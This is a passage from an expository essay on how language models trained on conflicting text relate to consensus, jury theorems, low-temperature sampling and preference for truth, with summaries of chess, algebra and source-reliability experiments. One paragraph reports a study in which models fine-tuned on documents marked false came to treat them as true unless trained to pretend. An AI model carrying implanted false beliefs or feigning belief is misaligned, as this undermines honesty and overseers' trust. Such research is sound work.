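where Var(p) is the variance of pᵢ across people. On the single-reasoner explanation of the promise example, everyone's pᵢ is 0.59, so the variance is zero and both rates are 48.4%. On the mixture explanation, pᵢ is 0.95 for holders and 0.05 for rejecters. People still disagree with one another 48.4% of the time but contradict themselves only 9.5% of the time.

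This calculation assumes that people answer afresh each time. If they remember their earlier answers, they may repeat them and look more settled than they are, so the retest should come after a long gap. A settled difference can also come from something other than differing standards, since someone who misread the instructions will probably make the same mistake again.

Romney and colleagues describe a retest in a domain where one shared answer key is plausible. The anthropologist Boster led Aguaruna informants, from the Peruvian Amazon, through gardens and asked them to name the variety of each manioc plant. The informants who agreed most with the group were also the most consistent when retested. Boster concluded that agreement with the group showed knowledge.

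If authors split 60/40 on the promise principle, holders and rejecters would be equally consistent with themselves, at 90.5%. But a holder would match a randomly chosen author 58% of the time and a rejecter only 42%, so self-consistency would no longer correlate with agreement with the group. Boster's result therefore supports a shared key for manioc, and doesn't merely show that some people are more careful than others.

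For cultural and moral questions, researchers more often have ratings from several people than repeated ratings from one. Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, asked native Arabic speakers to judge the cultural appropriateness of language models' answers to 1,623 sensitive prompts on subjects such as religion, family and politics. Three people, usually from different regions, rated each answer from 1 to 5 and had to explain every rating. Two raters were within one point of each other 74% of the time. Agreement was lowest on politics and gender.

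Altinisik and colleagues then examined the 50 answers, out of 9,738, whose ratings were most spread out. Every one had received both a 1 and a 5. Any three ratings that include both a 1 and a 5 are more spread out than any three that don't, so choosing the most extreme cases from such a large set could easily give this result even if careless slips were responsible.

The written explanations are better evidence, because people who make random mistakes don't usually have a principle to justify them. In almost all of these cases, the raters on both sides gave a coherent reason. Most often, one thought an appropriate answer should take an explicit Arab-Islamic position, while another wanted an even-handed account.

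Altinisik and colleagues conclude that some of the disagreement is irreducible. Their design can't establish this, because nobody rated the same answer twice, and a rater torn between the two criteria might have chosen the other criterion a month later. The ratings might still allow a test with pairs, because someone who really wants an explicit religious position should reward it consistently across prompts.

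### From questionnaires to web text

None of these tests shows that a shared key is correct, because a bias that everyone shares would also produce one dominant factor, positive competences and consistent retests. Romney and colleagues assume only that there is a cultural answer and that it is the same for all their informants.

People can also know a norm without accepting it. Someone who thinks promises are overrated may know what the neighbours expect of Anna, and may give that as the answer if asked what is proper. The Arabic speakers rated what was appropriate for an Arabic-speaking audience, which is closer to reporting a norm than to endorsing one. People will probably agree more when asked what is expected than when asked what is right, but a consensus norm requires agreement about what is right.

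The results also depend on who is in the sample. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 benchmarks that test language models on culture. They criticise treating countries as cultures and individual annotators as representatives of them, because this overlooks diversity within each culture. Pothugunta and Lalor partly made this assumption by fitting one key per country, but their method does measure how much the people in each country agree.

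All of these methods are harder to apply to a corpus than to a survey. A survey records who gave each answer, but web text rarely identifies its authors reliably. Usernames and bylines help in places, but a person may use several names or share one with others. The answers are also very sparse. Most authors never write about whether to keep a promise when breaking it would do more good overall, and those who do have chosen the subject themselves, often because they feel strongly about it. Authors also read one another. If a thousand people copy one columnist's argument, their agreement doesn't come from independent knowledge, but under the theory it would still count as evidence of competence.

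Long documents partly make up for the missing author names, since a single author often answers several related questions in the same essay. A base model has already learned from millions of such documents, so a developer could use it to test whether an author's answers are linked. The developer would put an author's "yes" about Anna in the prompt and see whether the predicted probability of a "yes" about Ben rises from 59% towards the 92% calculated earlier for the mixture.

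A network may also raise the probability of "yes" simply because the word has just appeared. The question of whether Anna may keep the money for another month is useful again here, because someone who holds the principle answers "no" to it. A network that had learned how views about promises go together would therefore move towards "no", rather than towards the "yes" expected from merely repeating words. Even then, the result would be evidence about how authors' answers cluster in the text the network has seen, and would not cover people who never write.

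## When sampling the most likely answer improves on the authors

A base model that has learned the promise example perfectly gives "yes" a probability of 59% for Anna's loan, so sampling from it returns "no" 41% of the time. A developer can avoid this by making the model always give its most probable answer, which here is "yes". If the single-reasoner explanation is right, the model is then correct every time, although the authors it learned from were correct only 59% of the time. Researchers have used this method to build models that outperform everyone who produced their training data. An eighteenth-century theorem about voting explains why it works.

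### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the theorem in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. If every member has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is greater than one half, and the members' errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

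Take three voters who are each right 59% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

0.59³ + 3 × 0.59² × 0.41 ≈ 0.63.

If each voter is right 59% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 97% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. After enough tosses, the share of correct votes settles near 59%, which is a majority. If each voter were right only 41% of the time, a majority of 101 voters would be wrong 97% of the time. With more than two options, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is more probable than each of the wrong answers.

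Miller (1996), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, tried this on 127 multiple-choice tests he had given to undergraduates. For each test he invented an extra student who answered every question with the class's most popular choice. Real students scored 61.7% on average and the invented one 86.6%. The best student on each test averaged 92.1%, so the invented student usually came close to the top of the class without beating everyone. Some questions had a tempting wrong option that attracted the same large share of students each time Miller reused the question, and voting can do harm in such cases.

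Shared errors are a bigger problem when language models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that three models with accuracies of about 82% reached only 82.9% by voting, compared with the roughly 91% expected if their errors were independent. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. These votes are among models, not authors, but models learn from overlapping text, so mistakes that many authors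 share may be part of the cause.

Shared evidence or a shared education can correlate voters' errors even when the voters don't influence one another. A theorist can restore independence by looking only at cases where these common causes take one particular form, such as a jury that has heard a convincing liar. But in some of those cases most voters will be wrong, so the assumption that each is right more often than not fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic theorem, in which adding voters still helps but the group never becomes infallible. If the shared evidence misleads people on 20% of questions and helps them on the rest, the majority of a million voters will still be wrong about 20% of the time.

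### From voting to temperature

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to trained models. The title refers to a model outperforming every expert that generated its training data, where an "expert" can be any source, however weak.

Suppose there are *k* experts, and expert *i* gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y | x). A randomly chosen expert answers each question, and every expert is equally likely to be the one. A model with the lowest possible log loss reproduces the resulting distribution, as an earlier section explained, so it equals the experts' average:

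f̄(y | x) = (1/*k*) Σ fᵢ(y | x).

A reward function r(x, y) scores every answer. Because the model's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, its expected reward is the average of their expected rewards. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70, the model scores 60. An average can't exceed the highest number in it, so a model that samples answers with the probabilities it has learned never beats the best expert (Proposition 1 in the paper).

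Temperature, written τ, is a setting that changes how a model samples. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

f_τ(y | x) = f̄(y | x)^(1/τ) / Σ f̄(y′ | x)^(1/τ).

At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change. In the promise example, the probability of "yes" rises from 59% to 67% at τ = 0.5 and 97% at τ = 0.1, and it approaches 100% as τ approaches 0. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proofs, but in the limit it also puts all the probability on the most probable answer.

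The most likely answer is the one with the most support across the experts, so low-temperature sampling amounts to a vote in which each expert can split a single ballot between several answers. This implies Proposition 2, which states that if the winner of this vote scores higher on average than the best expert, so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature.

The simplest case is a single expert who knows the best answer but sometimes gives a random one instead. Suppose there are ten possible answers and the expert picks at random from all ten 90% of the time. The correct answer then has a probability of 10% + 9% = 19%, and each wrong answer has 9%. A model trained on this expert's answers can therefore always be right at low temperature, even though the expert is usually wrong.

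Sampling the most likely answer improves on the authors when the single-reasoner model holds with noise and no bias. In the formula for the noisy reasoner, sampling at temperature τ replaces β with β/τ, so at a low temperature a model trained on careless authors writes as though they were careful. But β multiplies the bias as well as the ideal value, so where a shared bias has made a wrong answer the most popular, a low temperature makes the model wrong more often.

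In the other case Zhang and colleagues analyse, the experts specialise in different fields. Suppose there are four fields and four experts, each of whom knows a different field perfectly and guesses at random among five options in the other three. If the experts are weighted equally, the one who knows the answer adds 25 percentage points to its probability, and the other three together add 15 points to each of the five options. The correct answer therefore gets 40% and each wrong answer 15%. If questions are spread evenly across the fields, each expert is right on 40% of them, but the most likely answer is right on all of them.

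Sampling the most likely answer works because people who don't know the answer make different guesses. If the three non-specialists all believed the same falsehood, it would have a probability of 75%, and low-temperature sampling would repeat it every time.

### Chess players who beat their teachers

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from a collection of about a billion played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to continue written records of games one character at a time, without being given the board, the players' ratings or the rules. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. A model lost a game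 if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. They surpassed their caps only at low temperatures, as Proposition 1 would suggest. The model capped at 1500 didn't surpass its cap at all.

The improvement came mostly from a few important positions. Using Stockfish, the researchers compared the moves that the model capped at 1000 made at low temperature in 100 games with moves it might have made at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40%, a gain of 2.15 percentage points (±0.17). In most positions the difference was small, but in some it was more than five points. Weak players may play sensibly until one serious blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, the sound move can still be the most common.

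At low temperature, the model chose Stockfish's preferred move only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at a temperature of 1. In many positions the players' most common move was evidently not the best one, and changing the temperature cannot correct that.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In their view, a player rated 1000 is something like a 1500-rated player with added noise, but a player rated 1500 is not a noisy 2000-rated one. They measured diversity as the entropy of the moves that players chose in the same position, divided by its maximum value. Diversity was highest in the games capped at 1000 and lowest in those capped at 1500.

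The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm with three datasets. The entropy measure covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. Entropy also falls when players agree on a bad move, so a low value could reflect greater skill or more widely shared mistakes.

The researchers found a similar benefit from low temperatures when existing language models answered reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. They say that low temperatures remove errors, and that this is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

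### Other ways to surpass one's sources

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe three ways a model can outperform its authors: skill denoising (the voting effect), skill selection and skill generalisation. They studied all three with invented facts about fictional people and places, so that their models couldn't have learned the answers elsewhere. They trained the models on short paragraphs written by simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs.

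In the denoising experiment, every expert wrote about everything and made separate random errors. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, a fine-tuned GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model) answered more than 80% of questions correctly by always choosing its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, accuracy was close to that of a single expert.

Skill selection relies on people writing more about what they know. It drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, so a model can beat its best source even at ordinary temperature. For two experts *a* and *b*, a necessary condition is

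E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(*a* | x) − g(*b* | x))] > 0,

where r_a(x) is *a*'s expected reward on question x, g(*a* | x) is the share of text about x that *a* writes, and E is the average over the test questions. In words, whichever expert is better on a question should tend to write more about it.

Imagine a doctor and a lawyer who are always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 50%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that samples at a temperature of 1 scores 90%. If they write equally in both fields, the model scores 50%.

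In the experiment on selection, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. When there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects, the model came close to perfect accuracy. The more closely they kept to those subjects, the more accurate it was. Abreu and colleagues present selection as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but they seem to have generated each expert's false beliefs separately. The experiment is therefore better evidence that specialisation helps than that it can overcome shared misconceptions.

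Skill generalisation means combining facts when no single author knows all of them. One expert may know where a composer was born and another may know who is mayor of that town, though neither could name the mayor of the composer's birthplace. A model with a billion parameters got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for a shortcut that guesses from how often words occur together. More varied phrasing in the training text raised the model's score to 37%. When the model first wrote out the intermediate step, such as the name of the town, it got more than 60% right. Writing out the step turns the problem back into selection, because each step needs only a fact that some expert knows.

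Generalisation works here because all the experts describe parts of the same fictional world. A fact from one expert can extend a fact from another only if both are true of that world.

### One reward function for everyone

All these results use the same reward function r(x, y) for every expert, with no variable for the author. This is reasonable in chess, because the rules define winning. But a chess player may choose a risky opening because it leads to exciting games, and the experiment counts any resulting losses as mistakes.

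In the author-mixture model, each type of author has its own reward function. On the 60/40 explanation of the promise example, "yes" earns 1 by the holders' standard and 0 by the rejecters'. The trained model and its answers are the same as before, but its score now depends on whose standard applies:

| Standard for a good answer | Best authors | Model at temperature 1 | Model at lowest temperature |
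|---|---|---|---|
| The promise principle | 95% | 59% | 100% |
| Rejection of the principle | 95% | 41% | 0% |
| Each author's own view | 95% | 52% | 60% |

The low-temperature model does better than every author by the holders' standard but worse than every author by the rejecters' standard. The last row gives the chance that an answer matches the view of an author picked at random. Lowering the temperature raises that chance slightly, from 52% to 60%, but the authors express their own view 95% of the time.

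The corpus contains the answers but not the standards for judging them, so it can't show that answering "yes" every time is an improvement. In the other cases, the standard came from outside the votes. Miller had the answer key to his own tests, and the chess researchers had Stockfish and the results of games.

Miller also considers voters whose interests conflict, and his theorem for this case fits the promise example exactly. Each voter has a side they would favour if fully informed, and picks it with a fixed probability. If 60% of voters belong to the larger side and the probability is 95%, expected support for that side is again 59%. Miller calls the outcome "correct" if the same side would win with everybody fully informed. A large electorate usually reaches that outcome, provided the two sides are about equally good at identifying their own interests. So even when norms differ, low-temperature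 sampling can recover the position that most authors would take without their slips.

Choosing the most likely answer can also fail to recover the majority's considered view. Suppose 60% of authors hold a principle that implies "yes" but apply it correctly only 75% of the time, while the other 40% reject it and correctly answer "no" by their own view 95% of the time. The share of "yes" answers is then 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 47%, so the most likely answer is "no", even though most authors hold the principle.

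A developer might still think that an AI system should follow the most widely held norm, but the argument would then be about fairness or legitimacy rather than removing errors. It would need its own defence, partly because majorities on related questions can contradict one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* draws a similar distinction between voting to track the truth and voting to represent people's preferences fairly. They point out that the wording of a question can matter. Asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union invites a preference, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" seems to ask about a fact. People whose writing is in a corpus were not answering a common question, and "Anna should repay the loan" could express either a preference or a judgement about what is true.

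A moral realist, who believes that moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone thinks, can reply that the principle is true or false, so there is one reward function after all. The jury theorem is compatible with several views of morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it doesn't require moral facts independent of human beings, only a correct answer that the vote itself doesn't create.

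But the realist also needs authors to be right more often than wrong on this question, and we can't infer that from the count of 59%. It's also doubtful that they reached their answers independently, since many learned about promises from the same religions, schools and stories. Someone who trusts the majority here is relying on a belief about the quality of moral education, which may be well founded but doesn't come from counting answers.

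### Diversity of error and diversity of aim

Voting benefits from diversity when authors share a target. Their mistakes then scatter over many wrong answers, or at least different authors make them at different times, while the correct answer keeps getting votes from everyone. When authors have different targets, their answers cluster around each one. A vote then discards every answer but the largest group's, including ones that authors gave carefully and would give again.

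Entropy, the measure Zhang and colleagues used for chess, can't distinguish the two explanations. For Anna's loan it is 98% of its maximum on either one, so by this measure both corpora look equally promising for low-temperature sampling.

Diversity of aim does less harm if the model can tell whose answer it is predicting. Suppose it has read one author's answers to three questions that the promise principle settles, and then predicts a fourth at low temperature. On the 60/40 explanation, at least two of the three answers express the author's own view with probability

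0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 0.993.

The model follows the majority of the three earlier answers, so its fourth answer agrees with the author's view 99.3% of the time, compared with 95% for the author. This is an improvement by the author's own standard, and it is equally large for holders and rejecters. But the model answers "yes" about Ben's recital when it continues a holder's text and "no" when it continues a rejecter's, so a developer who wants one answer still has to choose which author to put in the prompt.

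## Training on contradictory text: random errors against consistent ones

Low-temperature sampling removes scattered errors from a trained model's answers. Training itself might also favour the truth. Suppose half the answers in a corpus are correct and half are wrong. A network with the lowest possible log loss would assign 50% probability to the correct answer to each question, but real networks are limited in size and training time, so they may learn one half of the text better than the other.

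When half the answers in a corpus are wrong and the errors are unrelated, the corpus resembles the output of one reasoner who makes many mistakes. It resembles the work of two schools of authors when the wrong answers all follow from one false rule.

### Algebra with two answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers from scratch on both kinds of corpus. The main corpus has 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In the random version, the wrong solution contains a plausible slip and ends at, say, 2x + 11. In the coherent version, the wrong solutions to all problems of one type use the same false rule. Here the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and gives a final answer of 2x + 5.

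Krestnikov adds up the probabilities a model gives to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. The model's score is the correct solution's share of that total. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%, and a higher score indicates a preference for the correct solution.

### Why comparing pairs exaggerates the preference

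Researchers more often use a simpler test called pair accuracy, which measures how often the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. The test is misleading when there are many ways to be wrong.

Suppose a problem has ten equally common wrong answers, and a model that matches frequencies puts 50% on the correct answer and 5% on each wrong one. Pair accuracy is 100%, because the correct answer is more probable than each wrong one. It would still be 100% if the model put just 20% on the correct answer and 8% on each wrong one. In the first example, measuring the correct answer's share against one wrong answer also gives too high a figure, 50/(50 + 5) or 91%. Only measuring it against all ten wrong answers together gives the right figure of 50%.

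The difference is large in practice. Krestnikov scored models with 86 million parameters, trained on random errors, in all three ways:

| Measure | Result | Excess over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 87.4% | 37.4 points |
| Share against the one wrong answer in the corpus | 77.6% | 27.6 points |
| Share against all possible wrong answers | 59.0% | 9.0 points |

The usual measures therefore overstate the preference for truth by a factor of three or four. They also make experiments hard to compare, because adding new kinds of error raises pair accuracy even if the model's preference stays the same.

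### A modest advantage over random errors

The table below gives the full score for four model sizes. In the second corpus, unlike the main one, each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution.

| Parameters | Random errors, main corpus | Random errors, second corpus | One false rule, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
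| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

On the main corpus, only the largest of these models prefers the correct solution to random errors. The smaller models' low scores don't show that they prefer falsehood, because a model that hasn't learned the mathematics spreads its probability over many wrong strings, which lowers its score whatever it was trained on. In a calibration test on related problems, where the ideal score is 100%, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64.1% after training on error-free text, while one with 86 million parameters scored 99.7%. Small models may therefore have a slight preference for truth that this score can't detect.

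When the wrong solutions follow one false rule, the preference for correct solutions disappears. On the main corpus, the correct solution's share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% across the four sizes. Length may partly explain why these shares are below 50%, because the false rule's solutions are slightly shorter on average. A model calculates the probability of a string by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which favours shorter strings. Among problems whose two solutions were equally long, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%.

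When errors are consistent, frequency matters much more than truth. Krestnikov made the false rule more common than the correct one and tested models with 3.5 million parameters. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one wrong answer. But it only records which answer a model prefers, so a model that gave the false answer exactly 60% probability on every problem would prefer it in every pair. The 72% therefore doesn't show that the models exaggerate how common the false rule is.

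Random errors mislead models less than consistent ones do, even when the random errors outnumber correct solutions. With four random wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that matched frequencies would score 20%, but the models with 86 million parameters scored 36.1%.

Random errors also lower accuracy less than a consistent false rule when a model writes out its most probable solution. Models of this size solved 52.8% of problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on a false rule. But as with low-temperature voting, the correct answer can be the most probable simply because the remaining probability is split among many wrong ones, so this gap doesn't show that the models favour true answers because they are true.

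### When the network can predict the error

One of several differences between a false rule and a random slip is that a network can learn to predict the answers the rule produces. To isolate the effect of this predictability, Krestnikov used multiplication problems with about 17 possible wrong answers each and varied only the method of choosing among them for the corpus.

In the easiest version to learn, the last digit of one number in the problem determines how much to add to the correct product. Suppose the rule adds 3 when that digit is 7. Then 347 × 28 becomes 9,719 instead of 9,716. Harder versions add up the last digits of two or three numbers first. In the hardest, the choice depends on all the numbers in the problem, and none of the models learned it. These are the scores of models with 474 million parameters on new problems:

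| How the corpus chooses the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From all the numbers in the problem | 54.8% |
| From three digits | 48.8% |
| From two digits | 49.2% |
| From one digit | 43.4% |

The pattern held in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct answer's share was always between 43% and 45% when one digit determined the error, and between 54% and 57% when the error was random. An error that depends on all the numbers is just as systematic as one that depends on a single digit, but it is effectively random to a network that can't learn the rule.

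The fall *below* 50% is harder to explain. Half of the training text is still correct, so a perfect predictor would score 50% however easy the false rule was. The models may have moved towards the false answers, or may just have become less sure of the correct ones. Krestnikov can't tell which, because the saved results contain only ratios of probabilities. The correct answer also remained more probable than the wrong answer given by the rule, with about 65% of their combined probability. So the experiment shows that correct answers lose their advantage when the errors follow a learnable rule, but not that networks come to favour the errors.

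A separate experiment is an exception to the finding that networks don't filter out a single false rule. The wrong answers came from a rule with one stored constant, and models with 86 million parameters assigned 55.6% of the probability to the correct answer. The figure was higher in smaller models, at 62.6% with 3.5 million parameters. Consistent errors therefore tended to survive in these experiments, but not always, and Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule decide the outcome.

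### Compression as an explanation

The title of Krestnikov's paper refers to an idea about why a network might prefer truth. A learner that tries to store its data as briefly as possible could describe a contradictory corpus by stating both systems, recording which one produced each answer, and then listing whatever the systems leave undetermined. The total length is

L(T₁) + L(T₂) + L(z₁, …, zₙ) + Σ L(aᵢ | T_zᵢ),

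where L means length, T₁ is the correct system, T₂ is the false one, zᵢ records which system produced answer i, and aᵢ is the answer itself. A false rule such as a(b + c) = ab + c is about as short as the correct rule, so the two should tie. Random errors have no short description, because the learner must record each one separately, and truth should win. If this were the whole story, the advantage of truth should grow steadily as the false system becomes longer to describe.

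Krestnikov tested that prediction twice, and it failed both times. In one test, each problem used a false rule chosen at random from a set. Increasing the set from two rules to ten raised pair accuracy from 79.1% to 90.1%, but the correct answer's share of the total probability fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. The models had only 3.5 million parameters, so part of the fall may reflect their poor mathematics.

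The other test lengthened a single rule from 1 stored constant to 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all possible wrong answers fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Both experiments had seemed to support the theory only because the models couldn't predict which wrong answer would appear. That uncertainty lowers the probability of any single wrong answer, so comparing the correct answer with just one makes the preference for truth look stronger than it is.

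The experiment with digits doesn't confirm the theory either. A rule that depends on one digit is easier to predict, but it also takes less space to store, so the result fits both explanations. Compression motivated the experiments, but Krestnikov now says none of them measured it.

### How much weight the results can bear

The paper is a preprint by a single author, Krestnikov, who had no dedicated funding. In the later version, he withdraws three claims from the first: that the preference for truth grows with the description length of the false system, that coherent errors do better than chance, and that the preference exists at every scale. These corrections, the published code and the more than 500 training runs make the remaining results more credible. But nearly all the evidence comes from artificial mathematics, and the largest model is far smaller than current commercial ones.

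Krestnikov also tested real text by replacing names, places and dates in Wikipedia paragraphs. When each item had the same replacement throughout the corpus, models of four sizes preferred the original paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they didn't filter out consistent falsehoods here either.

When the replacements were random, the models assigned a higher probability to the original in about 70% of pairs, which is not strong evidence of a preference for truth. A model that only matched frequencies would have done so in nearly every pair, because a typical paragraph contained eight replaceable items and so had an enormous number of possible false versions.

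Adding up the probabilities of all the alternatives doesn't work on natural text either. Even paragraphs with one replaceable name had about 2,800 possible replacements, which together outweighed the correct name. A model trained only on genuine paragraphs gave the correct name just 5.6% of the total probability. There is no good measure yet of whether networks prefer truth to random error in ordinary prose.

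Other experiments partly support the contrast between random and systematic errors. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models learned to handle longer and longer numbers by training on their own answers. They performed well even when random labels replaced up to 80% of the correct ones in the final stage of training. The models' own mistakes did more harm than random errors in data of comparable accuracy, presumably because the models' mistakes followed a pattern.

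Random noise can still be harmful. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) put the noise in the questions, and found that transformers failed to recover the true rule for a large class of functions of 0s and 1s. One reason is that a simpler rule can predict noisy data better than the true one. Suppose the answer depends on whether a string of ten 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, and each digit has a 10% chance of being copied wrongly. Applying the true rule to the copy gives the right answer only about 55% of the time, so a network gains little by learning it. Authors who reason well from garbled evidence might produce a similar corpus, and a network trained on it could fail to recover their shared standard even though their mistakes were random.

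### Which source a network follows

A network could do better than counting answers if it learned which sources are reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a model of 2.8 billion parameters on statements that a made-up alias, such as "xyz", stood for a famous person. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the second always conflicted with them.

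The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new statements, some with each tag, but without questions to check them against. In tests, the model relied more on the statements with the first tag. The effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. The result suggests that a network can learn from a source's past reliability how much to absorb from it later.

A source's "record" here means its agreement with the rest of the training text. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) show how much this agreement matters. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies of each in different styles, with equal numbers of copies. After fine-tuning, Meta's Llama 2 model preferred facts from newspaper-style text to those from novel-style text 63.9% of the time, and facts from well-spelled text to those from misspelled text 59.5% of the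 time. Each fact had only one conflicting alternative, so these preferences can't be explained by probability being split among many wrong answers.

Li and colleagues then added biographies of other people in which neutral text supported one style or the other. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the support was equal, and reversed when nine neutral texts agreed with the novel for every one that agreed with the newspaper. They also created a preference between two sets of invented newspapers by making one set agree with the majority. The model had apparently learned to favour whatever kind of text usually agreed with other text. In real corpora this may well favour accurate sources, since careful newspapers tend to agree about dates. On the promise principle, it would favour whichever side wrote more. These experiments used fine-tuning on artificial biographies, so it remains uncertain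 how strongly the same process operates in pre-training.

An explicit warning that a text is false may not stop a model from believing it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on documents with a notice that the contents were false. The models could recognise the notice when asked, but they came to treat the contents as true, except where the claims were egregious. The training avoided this only when it also taught the models to pretend that the documents were true.

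Trained models are also inconsistent when two sources conflict in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that 13 models generally preferred facts attributed to institutions, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently favoured the more reliable source. Llama models favoured whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often favoured the last. Models don't seem to rank sources by simple association either. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted how often news outlets appear alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in large collections of web text, and the counts didn't match the models' preferences. These tests concern how models use text in the prompt, which may differ from how they learn from text in training.

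### False rules and different values

A consistently applied false rule resembles a different value system in that both are predictable. Someone who believes that a(b + c) = ab + c will make the same mistake on the next problem, just as someone who rejects the promise principle will probably answer "no" about both Anna and Ben. Training on log loss does not push a network to discard either pattern. By contrast, Ravfogel and colleagues found a truth direction in a network trained on true statements and random false ones, where only the true statements formed a system the network could learn.

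The resemblance ends when somebody checks the answers. Setting x = 1 in 3(2x + 5) − 4x gives 3 × 7 − 4 = 17. The correct simplification, 2x + 15, also gives 17, but the false rule's answer, 2x + 5, gives 7. Almost everyone who used the false rule would accept this mismatch as proof of a mistake. The two groups of authors therefore still share a standard, and they disagree because half of them make the same systematic error. In the author-mixture model's terms, this heterogeneity is weak.

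Such checks in a corpus may help a network too. Krestnikov added tasks that depended on verifying the results of other tasks, and models with 86 million parameters then preferred the correct solution to the coherent false one in 60.5% of pairs, up from 51.4%. Only pair accuracy is available for this test, so the improvement may be partly an artefact.

Frequency alone can't reveal an error that most authors share. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes how, in data collected from scientific papers, a misread unit can spread from one paper to the next until most of them repeat it. It proposes checking the numbers against physics or tracing each one to its source.

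The promise principle can't be checked the way an algebraic rule can, by setting x = 1. Tracing each answer back to a parent or a church would explain the answer without showing that it was wrong. The network's small bias towards truth over random errors is also less likely to help here, because it appeared on problems where the errors could be spread across many different wrong answers. On a yes/no question, someone who accepts the principle but answers incorrectly by mistake gives the same "no" as someone who rejects it.

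## Would idealised authors agree?

Most people would give up a false rule of algebra once a simple check exposed it. The single-reasoner model can accommodate present disagreement about promises if authors on both sides would similarly come to agree after correcting their mistakes. This is a claim about what authors would think under better conditions, so the 59% figure neither supports nor refutes it.

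Let Vₐ(x, y) be the value that authors of type a now place on answer y in context x, mistakes included (Uₐ + bₐ in the earlier notation). Let I be an idealisation procedure, and let I(Vₐ) be the valuation these authors would reach by following it. There is full convergence if I(Vₐ) ranks the answers to every question in the same order for every type of author, partial overlap if the rankings match on only some questions, and no convergence if they match on hardly any. The single-reasoner model holds for morality as a whole only if there is full convergence, but with partial overlap it could still hold for particular questions. How far the rankings match depends on the choice of I, for which there are several well-known proposals.

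### Three ways to idealise

Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. An encyclopedic summary from the Swiss university EPFL lists the observer's traits: knowledge of every nonmoral fact, unlimited powers of perception, no personal interest in the outcome, no passions, consistency, and normality in all other respects. Firth excluded knowledge of moral facts because the observer's reactions are supposed to define those facts, so including it would be circular. In Anna's case, the observer would know exactly what the charity would do with the money and how the lender would feel, and would have no stake in either.

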